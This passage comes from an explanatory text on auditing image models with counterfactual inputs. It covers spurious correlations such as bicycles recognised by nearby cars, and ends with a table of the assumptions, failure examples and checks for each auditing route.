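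On the other hand, inputs that preserve every correlation can hide what a model relies on. A model that recognises bicycles by the cars around them will start to miss bicycles if the city closes a road to cars. An auditor can discover this in advance only by testing the model on bicycles without cars. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) used this kind of test on a model that estimates a number from a portrait. It added glasses to people's faces with an image editor and compared the estimates, which revealed that the model had learned a spurious correlation.

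The two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates unusual combinations from unnatural images. A bicycle on an empty road is a natural scene even if the auditor's collection has no example of it, but a blurred patch in place of a car is unnatural even if bicycles often appear without cars. The auditor should therefore break the correlation while keeping each image plausible, preferably by using real photographs from elsewhere. This isn't always possible, as with a zebra that has no stripes. If the two concepts always appeared together in the training data, the model's response to the new combination may be an accident of training. It still shows how this model behaves, but a retrained version might behave differently.

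### Which assumptions each route needs

An auditor needs only the first assumption in this table if she reports a conditional contrast solely as a description of her collection. The other assumptions matter if she interprets a score as an effect or claims to have found everything important.

| Assumption | Routes that need it | Example of failure | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated reference distribution | All | The contrast for cars is 0.64 in one city and −0.64 in another | Repeat the measurement on a second collection |
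| No unmeasured confounding | Selection, matching, surrogates | Cars get the credit for unlabelled bicycles | Calculate the robustness value |
| Overlap | Selection, matching, surrogates; also a generator's training data | Cars and bicycles always appear together | Count the examples of each combination |
| A concept that can change alone | All | "Night" can't be added while "day" remains | List what else may change and what must stay fixed |
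| A generator that hasn't learned the correlation | Generation, inpainting, rewriting | Ageing a woman's face adds a shadow like a beard | Run detectors for other concepts on both versions |
| Inputs realistic enough to be informative | Generation, editing | The output responds to a smudge | Recreate or edit the input without changing the concept |
| A list that includes the concepts that matter | Surrogates, adjusted comparisons, any claim of completeness | Nobody thought to list bicycles | See how much outputs vary among inputs with the same labels |
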